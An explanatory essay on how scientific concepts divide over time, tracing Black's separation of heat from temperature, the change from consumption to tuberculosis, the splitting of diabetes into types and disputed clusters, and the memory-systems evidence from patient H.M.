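Before Black, people commonly supposed that the heat needed to warm a body is proportional to its quantity of matter. Mercury is more than thirteen times as dense as water, so it should have warmed thirteen or fourteen times more slowly than the same volume of water. But when the Scottish physician George Martine placed equal volumes of the two in front of a fire, the mercury warmed almost twice as fast. Black found a "remarkable agreement" between this and Fahrenheit's mixtures, although Martine's result implies that mercury has about half the heat capacity of an equal volume of water, and Fahrenheit's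 implies two-thirds. Martine's result is closer to the modern figure of about 0.45, which means Black's first mixture would really have settled near 116 degrees.

Fahrenheit's result did not split the concept by itself. Boerhaave published it and took it to show that heat spreads through bodies in proportion to their volume, even though equal volumes of water and mercury had behaved differently. Black was not the first to realise that materials have different capacities for heat, but Le Moyne College, which reproduces extracts from his lectures, credits him with explaining and documenting this clearly.

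### Ice that takes in heat without warming

Black's second argument was that ice takes in a lot of heat as it melts without getting warmer. When he began lecturing at Glasgow in 1757, everyone he knew of believed that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to turn into water. He pointed out that a thaw would then melt a whole winter's snow within minutes, and the floods would sweep everything away. But snow can take weeks to melt, and ice in a thatched ice-house lasts into the summer. The ice takes in heat all that time, as anyone can feel by touching it, yet the water running off it is no warmer than the ice.

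Black measured this heat in two ways. In the first, he hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In Fenby's example figures, the water warmed at 14 °F an hour, while the ice took ten hours to melt. If ice takes in heat as fast as the water did at first, melting it took as much heat as warming the same mass of water by 140 °F. Williams (2012), in *Joseph Black and Latent Heat*, says Black demonstrated the ice's slow melting in lectures and dates his first account of the work to 23 April 1762.

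In the second method, Black mixed ice with hot water. Equal masses of boiling water and ice at its melting point produced water at 50 °F, so melting the ice had absorbed enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 144 °F. When he put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F, he ended up with water just ready to freeze. He called the heat that had disappeared "latent", meaning concealed.

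A temperature of 176 °F is 80 °C, so the last experiment is easy to work out in modern units. Take 1 kg of ice at 0 °C and 1 kg of water at 80 °C. Cooling the water to 0 °C releases

$$Q = mc\,\Delta T = 1 \times 4.184 \times 80 \approx 334.7 \text{ kJ}$$

where $m$ is the mass and $c$ is the specific heat of water in kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Melting the ice requires

$$Q = mL = 1 \times 333.6 \approx 333.6 \text{ kJ}$$

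where $L$ is the latent heat of melting. About 1 kJ is left over, which warms the resulting 2 kg of water by a little more than a tenth of a degree. With 1 kg of water at 0 °C in place of the ice, the mixture would have settled at 40 °C.

Describing this takes two quantities, one that is the same for ice and water at 0 °C and one that differs. If temperature were the only quantity, the hot water would have lost 80 degrees and nothing would have gained them. One would have to say that melting destroys heat and that freezing creates the same amount again. The amount of heat in a kilogram cannot be the only quantity either. It differs by 334 kJ between ice and water at 0 °C, yet the two give the same thermometer reading, and no heat flows between them when they touch.

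Black also had a case in which the temperature rises without heat coming in from outside. Fahrenheit had found that still water can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point. Shaking it makes part of it freeze at once, and the temperature jumps to the freezing point even though the surrounding air is colder. Black proposed that the freezing water releases the latent heat that had kept it liquid. Since melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, he had examples of heat gain and temperature rise each occurring without the other.

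### From caloric to energy

Black was inclined to think that heat is a kind of matter, but he insisted that people could measure it without knowing what it is. Antoine Lavoisier was less cautious and put "caloric", the matter of heat, in his table of chemical elements. Attempts to weigh it gave contradictory results. According to Semat and Katz's *Physics* (1958), in one of the most careful attempts Count Rumford heated a block of gold from the freezing point of water to bright red heat and found that any change in its weight was less than one part in a million.

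If a body stores heat, one can ask how much it contains in total. Black's assistant William Irvine had a theory that gave an answer. He thought that water has a greater capacity for heat than ice, so it holds more heat at the same temperature, just as a wide jar holds more than a narrow one filled to the same level. He took latent heat to be the difference between the amounts that water and ice hold at the melting point. Dividing the latent heat by the difference between the two capacities should then give the number of degrees from the melting point down to the point where a body has no heat. Johan Gadolin in Sweden calculated this point as about −1400 °F. Adair Crawford, working from oxygen and hydrogen, arrived at about −1500 °F and took the agreement as strong support for the theory.

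Absolute zero is about −460 °F. Fenby says the two men agreed by luck, because tiny errors in the heat capacities change the result greatly. Irvine's theory would have given the wrong answer even with accurate measurements. Modern values for ice and water put his point of no heat at roughly −250 °F, which is too high instead of too low.

Friction was a more basic problem for the idea of a stored, conserved fluid. Rubbing one's hands warms them with no hotter body nearby to supply the heat. In the 1840s James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in water and found that a given amount of work always produced the same warming. Suppose one person warms a kilogram of water by one degree over a flame and another warms a second kilogram by stirring it. Both kilograms have gained about 4.2 kJ, and no measurement can now tell them apart. There is therefore no answer to the question of how much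 heat each contains. What each contains is internal energy, $U$, and physicists write

$$\Delta U = Q + W$$

where $Q$ is the energy that enters because of a difference in temperature and $W$ is the work that something does on the body. They now use "heat" only for $Q$. A body can take in heat or give it off but does not contain any.

Black's "quantity of heat" covered both $U$ and $Q$. His mixtures involved no appreciable work, so the two changed by the same amount and he could not have told them apart, much as Newton's followers could not have told rest mass from relativistic mass at low speeds. Conservation of energy replaced conservation of heat in the mid-nineteenth century. Fenby remarks that much eighteenth-century writing about heat looks modern if one replaces "heat" with "energy". Physicists nevertheless kept the word "heat" for energy in transit ($Q$) and gave stored energy ($U$)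 a new name. The terms "latent heat" and "heat capacity" date from when they thought of heat as something a body holds.

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, even though physicists discovered new fundamental facts about temperature and found new ways to define it. If he is right, heat was the only successor of the Florentine concept that had to split again.

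### The undivided concept in schools

Many pupils still have something like the Florentine concept. Ezquerra and Ezquerra-Romano (2021), in *From Thermosensation to the Concept of Temperature*, point out that pupils often treat cold as a thing in its own right, the opposite of heat, although no physical quantity corresponds to it. They cite work by the education researcher Rosalind Driver, who found that pupils' intuitive ideas develop in the same order in different educational systems. This suggests that the ideas do not come mainly from how any one country teaches physics.

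Everyday language probably helps these misconceptions persist. Glessmer (2015) discusses an article about a class of roughly nine-year-old children who expected hats and sweaters to be hot inside, since adults had always told them to put on their "warm clothes". They tested this with thermometers and were confused when the readings did not rise, because they were still sure they were right. Most of them eventually accepted that some bodies produce heat while others, such as sweaters, only keep it from escaping, though this falls short of distinguishing heat from temperature.

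Children learn to make a similar split between weight and density. Smith and colleagues gave 78 children between three and nine years old tasks with objects of different sizes and materials. The five- to seven-year-olds had one concept that mixed "heavy" with "heavy for its size", while the eight- and nine-year-olds distinguished weight from density. Weight is extensive and density is intensive, as with heat and temperature. Weight and density may be easier to separate, because density is weight divided by volume. Boerhaave mistakenly thought that temperature was related to heat in the same way.

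Adolescents still have trouble with heat and temperature. In *Is heat hot?*, Wiser and Amin (2001) tried to change young adolescents' concept of heat by relating the physicists' use of the word to the everyday one. In everyday speech heat is hot, but in physics it is energy passing between bodies and has no temperature of its own. The lessons worked when they integrated the two views. Wiser and Amin think this fits with the difficulty pupils of this age have in accepting an everyday view and a scientific one as equally valid alternatives.

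## Consumption and diabetes

Doctors named consumption and diabetes after what they could see. People with consumption coughed and wasted away, as if something were eating them up, and people with diabetes passed large amounts of urine. Each name covered several diseases, but doctors revised the two categories in different ways. They replaced "consumption" with "tuberculosis", which excluded some of the old wasting diseases but included cases of swollen neck glands, crippled spines and disease in cattle. Doctors kept the name "diabetes" but repeatedly divided the category, and they still disagree about whether the newest divisions separate real groups of patients.

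### One disease or twenty

The older medical word for consumption was "phthisis", from the Greek for wasting. Ancient writers such as Hippocrates and Galen thought the disease consisted of abscesses or ulcers in the lungs, according to Johne's *History of Tuberculosis, with a Special Consideration of Tuberculosis in Cattle* (1884). When anatomists began to open bodies more often, they found small solid lumps in the lungs. They called these tubercles, a word they used for almost any lump, and did not at first connect them with consumption.

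Physicians divided phthisis into many forms. Boisseau, in *Tuberculosis and Pulmonary Phthisis* (1868), noted that one earlier author had listed fourteen, another sixteen and a third twenty. The French physician Gaspard Bayle recognised six in *Recherches sur la phthisie pulmonaire* (1810): tubercular, granular, cancerous, melanotic (black), calculous (stony) and ulcerous. He named them after what he saw in the lungs at autopsy.

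In 1819 René Laennec, the inventor of the stethoscope, replaced these with one disease. He argued that the lungs looked different because patients had died at different stages of it. A tubercle starts as a grey grain the size of a millet seed. It grows, turns yellow and crumbly like cheese, softens into pus and finally leaves a cavity. On this view, the same disease could produce a lung full of grains, a lung full of holes, and tubercles in the brain or the gut.

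Pierre Louis, another Paris physician, supported Laennec with a large series of autopsies. According to a contemporary review of his book, 358 of his patients died, 127 of them from phthisis, and forty who died of other diseases also had tubercles in their lungs. He reported that every patient who died of phthisis had them. But Louis held that tubercles were the essential character of phthisis, so he had a reason not to count a patient who wasted away without them as a case. François Broussais said he had often seen the complaint arise from chronic inflammation with no trace of tubercles. *Phthisis Pulmonalis*, another review of Louis, answered that there were other varieties of consumption but only one species of pulmonary phthisis, the one with tubercles, which settles the dispute partly by definition.

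The decision also came to apply to the everyday name. In *Consumption* (1860), Westmoreland, an Atlanta physician, wrote that other causes could destroy the lungs just as badly and produce the same symptoms, but that "consumption" did not properly apply to those cases. So cancers and other wasting diseases of the lung were already being dropped from the category more than twenty years before anyone knew what caused tubercles.

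### The trouble with cheese

Laennec had also counted all cheesy matter as tuberculous, even where he could find no separate tubercles. In the 1850s the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow showed that this was a mistake, because many kinds of diseased tissue can turn cheesy, including some tumours and ordinary inflammations. Virchow therefore reserved "tubercle" for the tiny nodules. He excluded cheesy pneumonia and scrofula, a disease of swollen and often cheesy lymph glands, usually in the neck.

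His criticism was correct, but most people who died of phthisis had both nodules and cheesy masses in the same lung, so his new boundary separated lesions that usually occurred together. Physicians began to multiply the forms of the disease again. According to Boisseau, a school in Strasbourg recognised two kinds of phthisis, Felix Niemeyer recognised three, and Charles Bouchard seemed ready to admit four: nodules alone, cheesy pneumonia alone, nodules followed by cheesy pneumonia, and the reverse. Lebert, in *Pathogenesis* (1868), blamed Bayle and Laennec for half a century of confusion between the two processes. By 1873 Hand could report, in *Phthisis as Related to Syphilis and Scrofula*, that physicians no longer thought phthisis was even generally tuberculous.

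Microscopes did not settle whether phthisis was one disease or two. Bouchard said that nodules caused by ordinary inflammation had cells up to 0.015 millimetres across, while the cells of true tubercles were no larger than 0.008. Boisseau replied that the best microscopists could not tell the two apart, and that nobody could once both had turned cheesy. He was largely right in thinking that phthisis was one disease, but he admitted that anatomy could neither prove nor disprove that a given cheesy mass had begun as a tubercle.

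Comparing ages at death did not settle whether scrofula and consumption were one disease, either. *Scrofula; Its Nature, Its Causes, Its Prevalence, and the Principles of Treatment*, a review of a book by a Mr Phillips, reports that 60 per cent of the people who died of scrofula in London in 1840–41 were under fifteen, against 21 per cent of those who died of consumption. Phillips took this as evidence of two diseases. The reviewer doubted the figures because it was unclear what counted as a "death from scrofula". Even perfect figures would have left the question open, since a single disease can affect the glands of children and the lungs of adults. The French physician Jean Lugol argued on anatomical grounds that scrofula and tubercle were identical. *Scrofula*, a review of his work, mentions that Thomas Sydenham had called phthisis (consumption) "scrofula of the lungs" in the seventeenth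 century.

### Villemin's animals and Koch's bacillus

Researchers solved the problem by testing what diseased tissue did to a healthy animal instead of comparing how tissues looked. In 1865 the French military surgeon Jean Antoine Villemin showed in animal experiments that phthisis was infectious, as Frith (2014) recounts. He inoculated the animals with tuberculous material from people and from cattle with "pearl disease", which covers the lining of the chest and belly with nodules. Material from both sources produced tuberculosis.

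Other researchers repeated the experiments and got contradictory results. Robert Koch, the German bacteriologist who later found the cause of the disease, explained why in *Etiology of Tuberculosis*. Many infectious materials, when placed under the skin, produce cheesy deposits that look much like tuberculous ones. Villemin's opponents could therefore claim to have caused tuberculosis with matter from patients who did not have it.

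Julius Cohnheim and Carl Salomonsen avoided this problem by inoculating the front chamber of a rabbit's eye, where they could watch the results. Other infectious material caused a brief inflammation. Tuberculous material had no visible effect at first, but then small grey nodules appeared on the iris and turned yellow and cheesy, and the disease spread to the glands, lungs and other organs. Nobody had seen a rabbit develop this condition of the iris spontaneously, so the experimenters could be confident that the inoculation had caused it.

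In *The Aetiology of Tuberculosis* (1882), Koch identified what the inoculations had transmitted. He left tissue in an alkaline blue dye for about a day and then applied a brown one. The brown replaced the blue everywhere except in some very thin rod-shaped bacteria. (Leprosy bacteria also stayed blue.) He then grew the rods on solidified blood serum, where colonies became visible to the naked eye only in the second week. Injecting the cultures into animals produced tuberculosis with all but one of his methods, or perhaps in all but one of his trials. Untreated animals kept in the same way stayed healthy.

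Koch also used cultures to compare conditions that pathologists had argued about for decades. He grew the bacillus directly from the lungs of two people with tubercles scattered through the body, from a case of Virchow's cheesy pneumonia, from two cavities in phthisical lungs, from cheesy abdominal glands, from two freshly removed scrofulous glands, and from diseased cattle and guinea pigs. He could find no difference between the cultures. Virchow had separated cheesy pneumonia and scrofula from tubercle, but they had the same cause. Laennec's grouping was mostly right, although he had relied on the cheesy matter, which Virchow correctly said was not proof of tubercle.

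Koch restored only part of scrofula to the category. He also inoculated guinea pigs with scrofulous glands and with growths from diseased joints in which he had found no bacilli, and none of the animals fell ill. This is better evidence than microscopy alone, because slowly developing cases contain so few bacilli that an observer can easily miss them. Scrofula therefore also split, into tuberculosis and swollen glands that only looked like it.

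The category of consumption therefore lost some conditions and gained others. Lung cancer and lungs damaged by coal dust no longer belonged. Infected neck glands were added, along with lupus (a disease of the skin), Pott's disease, which bends the spine, and "white swelling" of the joints. Few people would have called a child with a crooked back consumptive. Physicians adopted "tuberculosis" for the new category, and "consumption" gradually became a historical term.

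Koch also declared tuberculosis in cattle identical to the human disease. Bacteriologists later distinguished the cattle bacillus from the human one, though they are closely related and both can infect people. This distinction divides tuberculosis into subtypes, much as chlorine has two stable isotopes, and it matters more to milk inspectors than to doctors examining a cough.

### Sweet urine and tasteless urine

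"Diabetes" comes from the Greek for a siphon. The physician Aretaeus used it for an illness that caused constant thirst, heavy urination and weight loss. According to *Type I Diabetes Mellitus*, Indian physicians had noticed much earlier that some patients' urine attracted ants, and called the disease *madhumeha*, "honey urine". The English physician Thomas Willis tasted his patients' urine and in 1674 added the Latin word *mellitus*, "honeyed", to the name. In 1776 Matthew Dobson measured the sugar in diabetic patients' urine.

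Some people pass as much urine as those with diabetes mellitus, but without sugar in it. In the 1790s the German physician Johann Peter Frank distinguished the two conditions, and the one without sugar became known as diabetes insipidus, or "tasteless" diabetes. In diabetes mellitus, sugar builds up in the blood, spills into the urine and draws water with it. In diabetes insipidus, the kidneys fail to retain water because the body makes too little of the hormone vasopressin or because the kidneys do not respond to it.

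"Diabetes" remained the word for both kinds, but most people came to use it only for the sweet kind. As a result, hospital staff who saw "diabetes" in a patient's notes sometimes checked the blood sugar and withheld the replacement hormone the patient needed, and some patients died. In 2022 an international working group of endocrinologists proposed new names, arginine vasopressin deficiency and arginine vasopressin resistance, and recommended giving the old name in brackets for a transitional period. The names were changed because sharing one was dangerous, not because of any new discovery about the disease. Doctors had known for more than two centuries that the two kinds of diabetes were different.

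### Himsworth's test

Diabetes mellitus then turned out to be more than one disease. In January 1922, Frederick Banting and Charles Best in Toronto treated fourteen-year-old Leonard Thompson with an extract of animal pancreas that later became known as insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar from the blood. The treatment saved patients who would otherwise have died, but according to *A Historical and Epistemological Review of Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, it also strengthened the belief that diabetes was simply a lack of insulin.

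High blood sugar can mean that the body makes too little insulin or that it responds poorly to the insulin it makes. The English physician Harold Himsworth devised a test that distinguished the two, and he published the results in 1936. He gave patients sugar by mouth and insulin into a vein at almost the same time, then took a series of blood samples. Because he had supplied insulin, a shortage could no longer explain a rise in blood sugar. The insulin held blood sugar down in some patients, whom he called insulin-sensitive, but failed to prevent a steep rise in others, whom he called insulin-insensitive. The sensitive patients tended to be younger and thinner, and their illness had usually begun more suddenly.

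This difference in how patients responded to insulin did not explain why the sensitive patients lacked it, and for decades it had little effect on how doctors classified the disease. Methods of measuring insulin improved first. According to *The WCIRDC 2023*, a report on a conference about insulin resistance, Joseph Bornstein developed the first biological test for insulin in 1949, and with R. D. Lawrence he confirmed that some diabetics had insulin available in their blood and others had none. Solomon Berson and Rosalyn Yalow published a far more sensitive method in 1960, after reviewers had spent years recommending that a journal reject their work.

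In 1974 Gian Franco Bottazzo, Deborah Doniach and a colleague in London reported that some diabetic patients had antibodies against the cells of the pancreatic islets, the clusters of tissue that make insulin. This suggested that the patients' immune systems were destroying those cells, which would explain one kind of diabetes but not the other. *Type 2 diabetes subgroups and potential medication strategies* reports that in 1979 an international group established a classification that included type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes, which appears in pregnancy.

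Type 1 now had its own cause. Type 2 was largely what remained, and it accounts for 90 to 95 per cent of all cases. It includes heavy people whose bodies resist insulin and lean people who make too little of it. Researchers soon asked whether to divide it too.

### Five clusters in southern Sweden

The best-known attempt came in 2018 from Emma Ahlqvist, Leif Groop and colleagues. They studied 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in Scania, the southernmost province of Sweden, a figure that *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* gives. They used six variables:

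- antibodies against glutamic acid decarboxylase, an enzyme in the insulin-producing cells (GADA for short), which are a sign of an immune attack
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index, or BMI, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres
- HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months
- an estimate of how much insulin the patient makes
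- an estimate of how strongly the patient's body resists insulin

The last two come from a formula that uses fasting blood samples. The researchers put everyone with the antibodies into one group and sorted the rest by computer, using a method called *k*-means. A researcher chooses the number of groups, *k*. The program places *k* centres among the patients, assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats this until nothing changes. It is looking for the grouping that makes

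$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

as small as it can, where $x_i$ is the list of measurements for patient $i$, $C_j$ is the $j$th group and $\mu_j$ is its centre. With four groups for the patients without antibodies, there were five clusters in all. The descriptions below follow Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, and most of the complications come from Herder and Roden (2022), in *A novel diabetes typology*.

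| Cluster | Typical patient | Complications that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | antibodies, early onset, low BMI, little insulin | ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) at diagnosis |
| Severe insulin-deficient | the same but without antibodies | ketoacidosis at diagnosis, eye disease, nerve damage |
| Severe insulin-resistant | late onset, high BMI, high resistance | kidney disease, fatty liver |
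| Mild obesity-related | early onset, high BMI, low resistance | none as marked |
| Mild age-related | late onset, low BMI, low resistance | none as marked |

The first cluster corresponds to type 1 and the other four divide type 2. If the division is sound, a doctor could warn a newly diagnosed patient about kidney or eye problems years in advance. The systematic review *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* (Misra, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) found 22 studies that identified the same four type 2 clusters in different populations, and 12 that confirmed links with later outcomes.

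### Groups or a gradient

Neither kind of confirmation shows that the groups exist in nature. Suppose somebody divides all adults into four bands by age. Death rates will differ between the bands in Sweden, Japan and Brazil. Doctors may find the bands useful, but nobody would conclude that there are four kinds of adult, because age is continuous. *K*-means also divides data whether or not they contain gaps, because it always returns as many groups as the researcher requests.

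It therefore matters how the later studies found the clusters. Some took the centres from the Swedish data and assigned new patients to the nearest one. Others ran the program afresh but fixed the number of groups at four. Only a study that left the number open could have discovered that four was wrong. Mori and colleagues cite another group's count, in which 18 of 43 replication studies left the number open and seven of those 18 recovered the four clusters. A Danish study that used the same procedure found three. Four of the 18 studies lacked the estimates of insulin production and resistance, without which the insulin-resistant cluster is hard to find, so seven in 18 somewhat understates how well the clusters replicate.

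The most direct test is a simulation by Aoki and colleagues. They created imaginary patients who did not fall into groups, but whose measurements were correlated about as strongly as in real patients. HbA1c, for instance, rose with fasting blood sugar and was somewhat lower in people who developed diabetes later in life. When the researchers ran *k*-means on these data, they got the same four clusters. The correlations came from a trial of people who had had diabetes for nearly nine years on average and also had heart disease, so the simulation may not match newly diagnosed patients. But it shows that correlation alone can produce the four clusters, so they would turn up in study after study even if type 2 diabetes were a continuum.

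A second sign of a continuum is that many patients lie near the boundaries between clusters. Mori and colleagues give the example of two 58-year-old women whose measurements differ only in BMI, which is 30.0 for one and 30.5 for the other. For a woman 1.7 metres tall, that difference is about 1.5 kilograms. The program puts the first woman in the age-related cluster and the second in the obesity-related one. In a German study, almost a quarter of patients changed cluster within five years.

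Borderline cases alone do not invalidate a division. Some patients have antibody levels right at the cut-off between type 1 and type 2, and few doctors conclude that the two types are one. It matters more whether such patients are the exception. One group of researchers scored the certainty of each assignment from 0, for a patient who fits no cluster better than another, to 1, for a patient who clearly belongs in one. Among 859 people in the German study the median was 0.13, which means the typical patient was hard to place.

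Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, asked the more practical question of whether knowing a patient's cluster helps a doctor predict more than the measurements alone would. They used two large drug trials, ADOPT and RECORD, each with more than 4,000 participants. They found similar clusters in ADOPT, though they had set the number of type 2 clusters to four. They then compared predictions based on the clusters with predictions based on the measurements.

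Age at diagnosis alone explained 9 per cent of the variation in how fast blood sugar worsened, and the clusters explained 8 per cent. The clusters differed in how many patients developed chronic kidney disease, but those with the most kidney disease had started with the worst kidney function. A simple measurement of kidney function at the start predicted the disease better than the clusters did. A model with a few ordinary measurements explained 33 per cent of the variation in response to sulfonylureas, drugs that make the pancreas release more insulin, while the clusters explained 20 per cent. The gap was similar or larger for the two other drugs in the trials.

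The team also tested what would happen if doctors followed each method. They built both using data from ADOPT, then used them to pick the best drug for each patient in RECORD. RECORD had assigned drugs at random, so some patients had received the recommended drug and others had not. HbA1c fell by 3.9 mmol/mol more in patients who had received the model's recommended drug than in those who had not. For the clusters' recommendations, the difference was 1.8 mmol/mol. The model needed only sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c, which clinics already have, whereas the clusters also require a fasting insulin or C-peptide test that most clinics do not routinely run.

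These results are good reasons not to choose drugs by cluster, but they do not prove that type 2 diabetes has no subtypes. Assigning a patient to one of four clusters discards information about where in the cluster the patient lies, so continuous measurements have an advantage even when real groups exist. Both trials also excluded people with poor kidney function, which made it harder to detect kidney risk, the most striking feature of the insulin-resistant cluster.

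Ahlqvist and colleagues can also point to evidence they did not use to sort the patients. People in the insulin-resistant cluster have more fat in their livers and, unlike people in the other clusters, do not show a raised genetic tendency to make too little insulin. Independent differences like these normally support a division, but here the support is weaker than it looks, because a cut through a gradient could produce the same differences. Even if patients varied continuously, selecting the most insulin-resistant would pick out people whose diabetes owes less to a shortage of insulin.

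Koch showed that the tuberculosis bacillus was either present or absent, and that a healthy animal given it developed the disease. No combination of weight, age and cough could have replaced that test. Type 2 diabetes may have no comparable single cause. In what researchers call the palette model, several processes contribute to each patient's illness in different proportions, as a painter mixes a few colours into many shades. Ahlqvist's group accepts that the processes overlap but assumes that one predominates in most patients. In *Type 2 diabetes*, a review of the evidence, Pearson (2019) doubted that four categories could capture so much variation. The evidence currently fits the palette model better. To overturn it, researchers will need to find patients clustering around distinct causes without fixing the number of clusters beforehand.

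### When cause, course and treatment disagree

Doctors have accepted divisions between diseases because the causes differ, because patients fare differently, or because they need different treatment. They grouped the forms of tuberculosis by their shared cause. The illness ranged from a swollen gland that lasted for years to a fever that killed in weeks, and in 1882 no treatment worked on any form. Koch had worked for public health, and left it to others to say whether surgeons and pathologists could use his discovery. Knowing the cause mattered for public health because it gave officials something definite to do, such as disinfecting patients' sputum. From the 1940s, doctors could also treat the different forms with the same antibiotics, which worked against the bacillus in lungs, glands and bones.

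Diabetes has been harder to classify. The 1979 classification also named the types by treatment, calling type 1 "insulin-dependent" and type 2 "non-insulin-dependent". But many people with type 2 eventually need insulin, even though the cause of their disease has not changed. In 1997 an American expert committee recommended dropping both terms. Some adults with the antibodies of type 1, on the other hand, manage without insulin for months or years, so they have type 1 by cause but type 2 by early treatment. The Swedish clusters place them with type 1, according to *Phenotypic and genetic classification of diabetes*. They also separate the autoimmune cluster from the insulin-deficient one because only the first has the antibodies, although patients in both lack insulin and look much alike.

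Two clusters can also differ in mechanism and still be best treated with the same drug. Mori and colleagues know of only one trial designed in advance to test whether the clusters respond differently to treatment. Dwibedi and colleagues compared two newer kinds of diabetes drug, GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors, in 126 people from the insulin-deficient cluster and 113 from the insulin-resistant one. The GLP-1 receptor agonist lowered HbA1c more in both clusters, by 8.6 mmol/mol in the first and 7.8 in the second, and its advantage was larger in patients who started with higher HbA1c. The trial lasted only six months and its participants had fairly mild diabetes, so it could not show whether the drugs protect the kidneys of one group more than the other.

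Some researchers have therefore stopped using categories to choose a drug. Dennis and others have since built a model from more than 100,000 courses of treatment in British general practice. It uses nine routine measurements to predict how far each of five classes of drug would lower a patient's HbA1c. HbA1c improved by about 5 mmol/mol more in patients whose treatment matched the prediction than in those whose treatment did not. In clinical trials, where patients started with lower HbA1c, the difference was about 2 mmol/mol. The two 58-year-old women on either side of the cluster boundary get the same recommendation. Mori and colleagues think the clusters may still help researchers look for causes, which a model built for prediction does not reveal.

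The newest proposed type has revived the argument over causes. In April 2025 the International Diabetes Federation endorsed the name "type 5 diabetes" for a form that affects thin people who were undernourished early in life, mostly in poorer countries. The World Health Organization had introduced a category for malnutrition-related diabetes in 1985 but removed it in 1999 because the evidence that malnutrition causes diabetes was too weak. Supporters of type 5 say these patients make too little insulin but respond to it well, and show no sign of an immune attack. They add that ordinary doses of insulin can be dangerous for people who cannot count on regular meals.

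By those measurements, a person with type 5 would look much like a member of the Swedish insulin-deficient cluster. The case for a separate type depends on showing that early undernourishment damages insulin production in a distinct way. Doctors can act on the need for careful dosing without settling that question. The federation's endorsement does not bind the World Health Organization, which keeps its own classification.

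## Memory

A person can remember last night's dinner, remember that Canberra is the capital of Australia and remember how to ride a bicycle. In each case, past experience or learning still affects what the person can think or do. People already distinguish facts from skills when they say "remember that" for one and "remember how" for the other. According to Squire (2009), *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, until the 1950s most researchers thought memory was spread widely over the brain's cortex and integrated with perception and intelligence. Patients who lost one kind of memory but kept another persuaded most researchers that the brain has several memory systems. Some psychologists think a single system could account for much of this evidence.

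### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, brain damage lowers a patient's score on one task but not on another. This may happen only because the first task is harder. For example, people with failing eyesight become unable to read small print before headlines, even though the eye uses the same system for both.

A double dissociation adds a second patient, who fails the task the first patient passes and passes the one the first patient fails. Suppose scores on tasks A and B both depend on a single quantity, such as the overall strength of a person's memory, and more of it never lowers either score. If Ann beats Bob on task A, she must have more of it, so she can't do worse than Bob on task B. If she does, the scores depend on at least two quantities.

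In a thesis at McGill University, Corsi found that patients who had lost part of the left temporal lobe, the region of the brain behind the temple, had trouble learning verbal material, while those who had lost part of the right had trouble learning non-verbal material. Because each group had trouble with a different task, the results can't be explained by one task being harder alone.

A double dissociation shows that two things can fail separately, but it doesn't show that they are two systems. A car's brakes can fail while its steering works, and vice versa, yet both are parts of one car. The evidence from patients leaves open whether to call the two things systems, parts or stages.

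### H.M.

H.M. was an American assembly worker whose epileptic seizures had become so severe that he could not work. On 1 September 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described H.M. and nine other patients in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When Milner tested H.M. in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He had talked to another doctor just before he came into the room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. Yet his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. The paper gives both an IQ and a memory quotient for five of the patients, and the average on each scale is about 100.

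| Patient | Tissue removed, measured back from the tip of the temporal lobe | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | both sides, 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | both sides, 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | both sides, 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | both sides, 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | one side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

Scoville and Milner concluded that memory suffers when the removal on both sides reaches the hippocampus, and that the loss is worse the more of the hippocampus is removed. The first conclusion fits the table well, but the second is less certain, because another patient lost 6 cm on both sides and remembered more than D.C. did. The measurements were also the surgeon's estimates. Scans of H.M.'s brain in the 1990s showed that the damage extended a little over 5 cm, not the 8 cm he had estimated. The operation had also removed the amygdala and some of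 the cortex around the hippocampus, and Squire reports that damage to the hippocampus alone causes a much milder loss.

H.M. could still hold things in mind for a short time. He could repeat six or seven digits, and he once kept a three-digit number in mind for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it with an elaborate scheme. As soon as his attention moved elsewhere, he forgot the number and that he had been trying to remember it. He forgot faces and abstract designs, which are hard to rehearse, in less than a minute. Researchers took this as evidence that immediate memory and long-term memory are separate.

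Milner then asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Most people find this very awkward at first because the hand seems to go the wrong way. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Memory*, H.M. did thirty trials over three days and improved from day to day, although at the end he did not remember doing the task before.

Milner published no scores from healthy people for comparison. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) includes them. The amnesic patients learned mirror tracing as well as the controls and could apply the skill to a new pattern. H.M. still had the skill a year later.

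Suzanne Corkin found a similar contrast within a single task. She had H.M. use a stylus to learn a route through a maze by touch. He got faster with practice but made as many wrong turns as before, so he was learning how to move the stylus but not which way to go.

*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M.'s case does not separate skill from knowledge as cleanly as people suppose, because somebody told him what to do each time he did the mirror task, and he used those instructions. The paper is right that H.M. could not have performed the task without knowing some facts. But the controls had the same instructions on their first trial as on their last, so the instructions can't explain why anyone improved, and the improvement is what H.M. retained.

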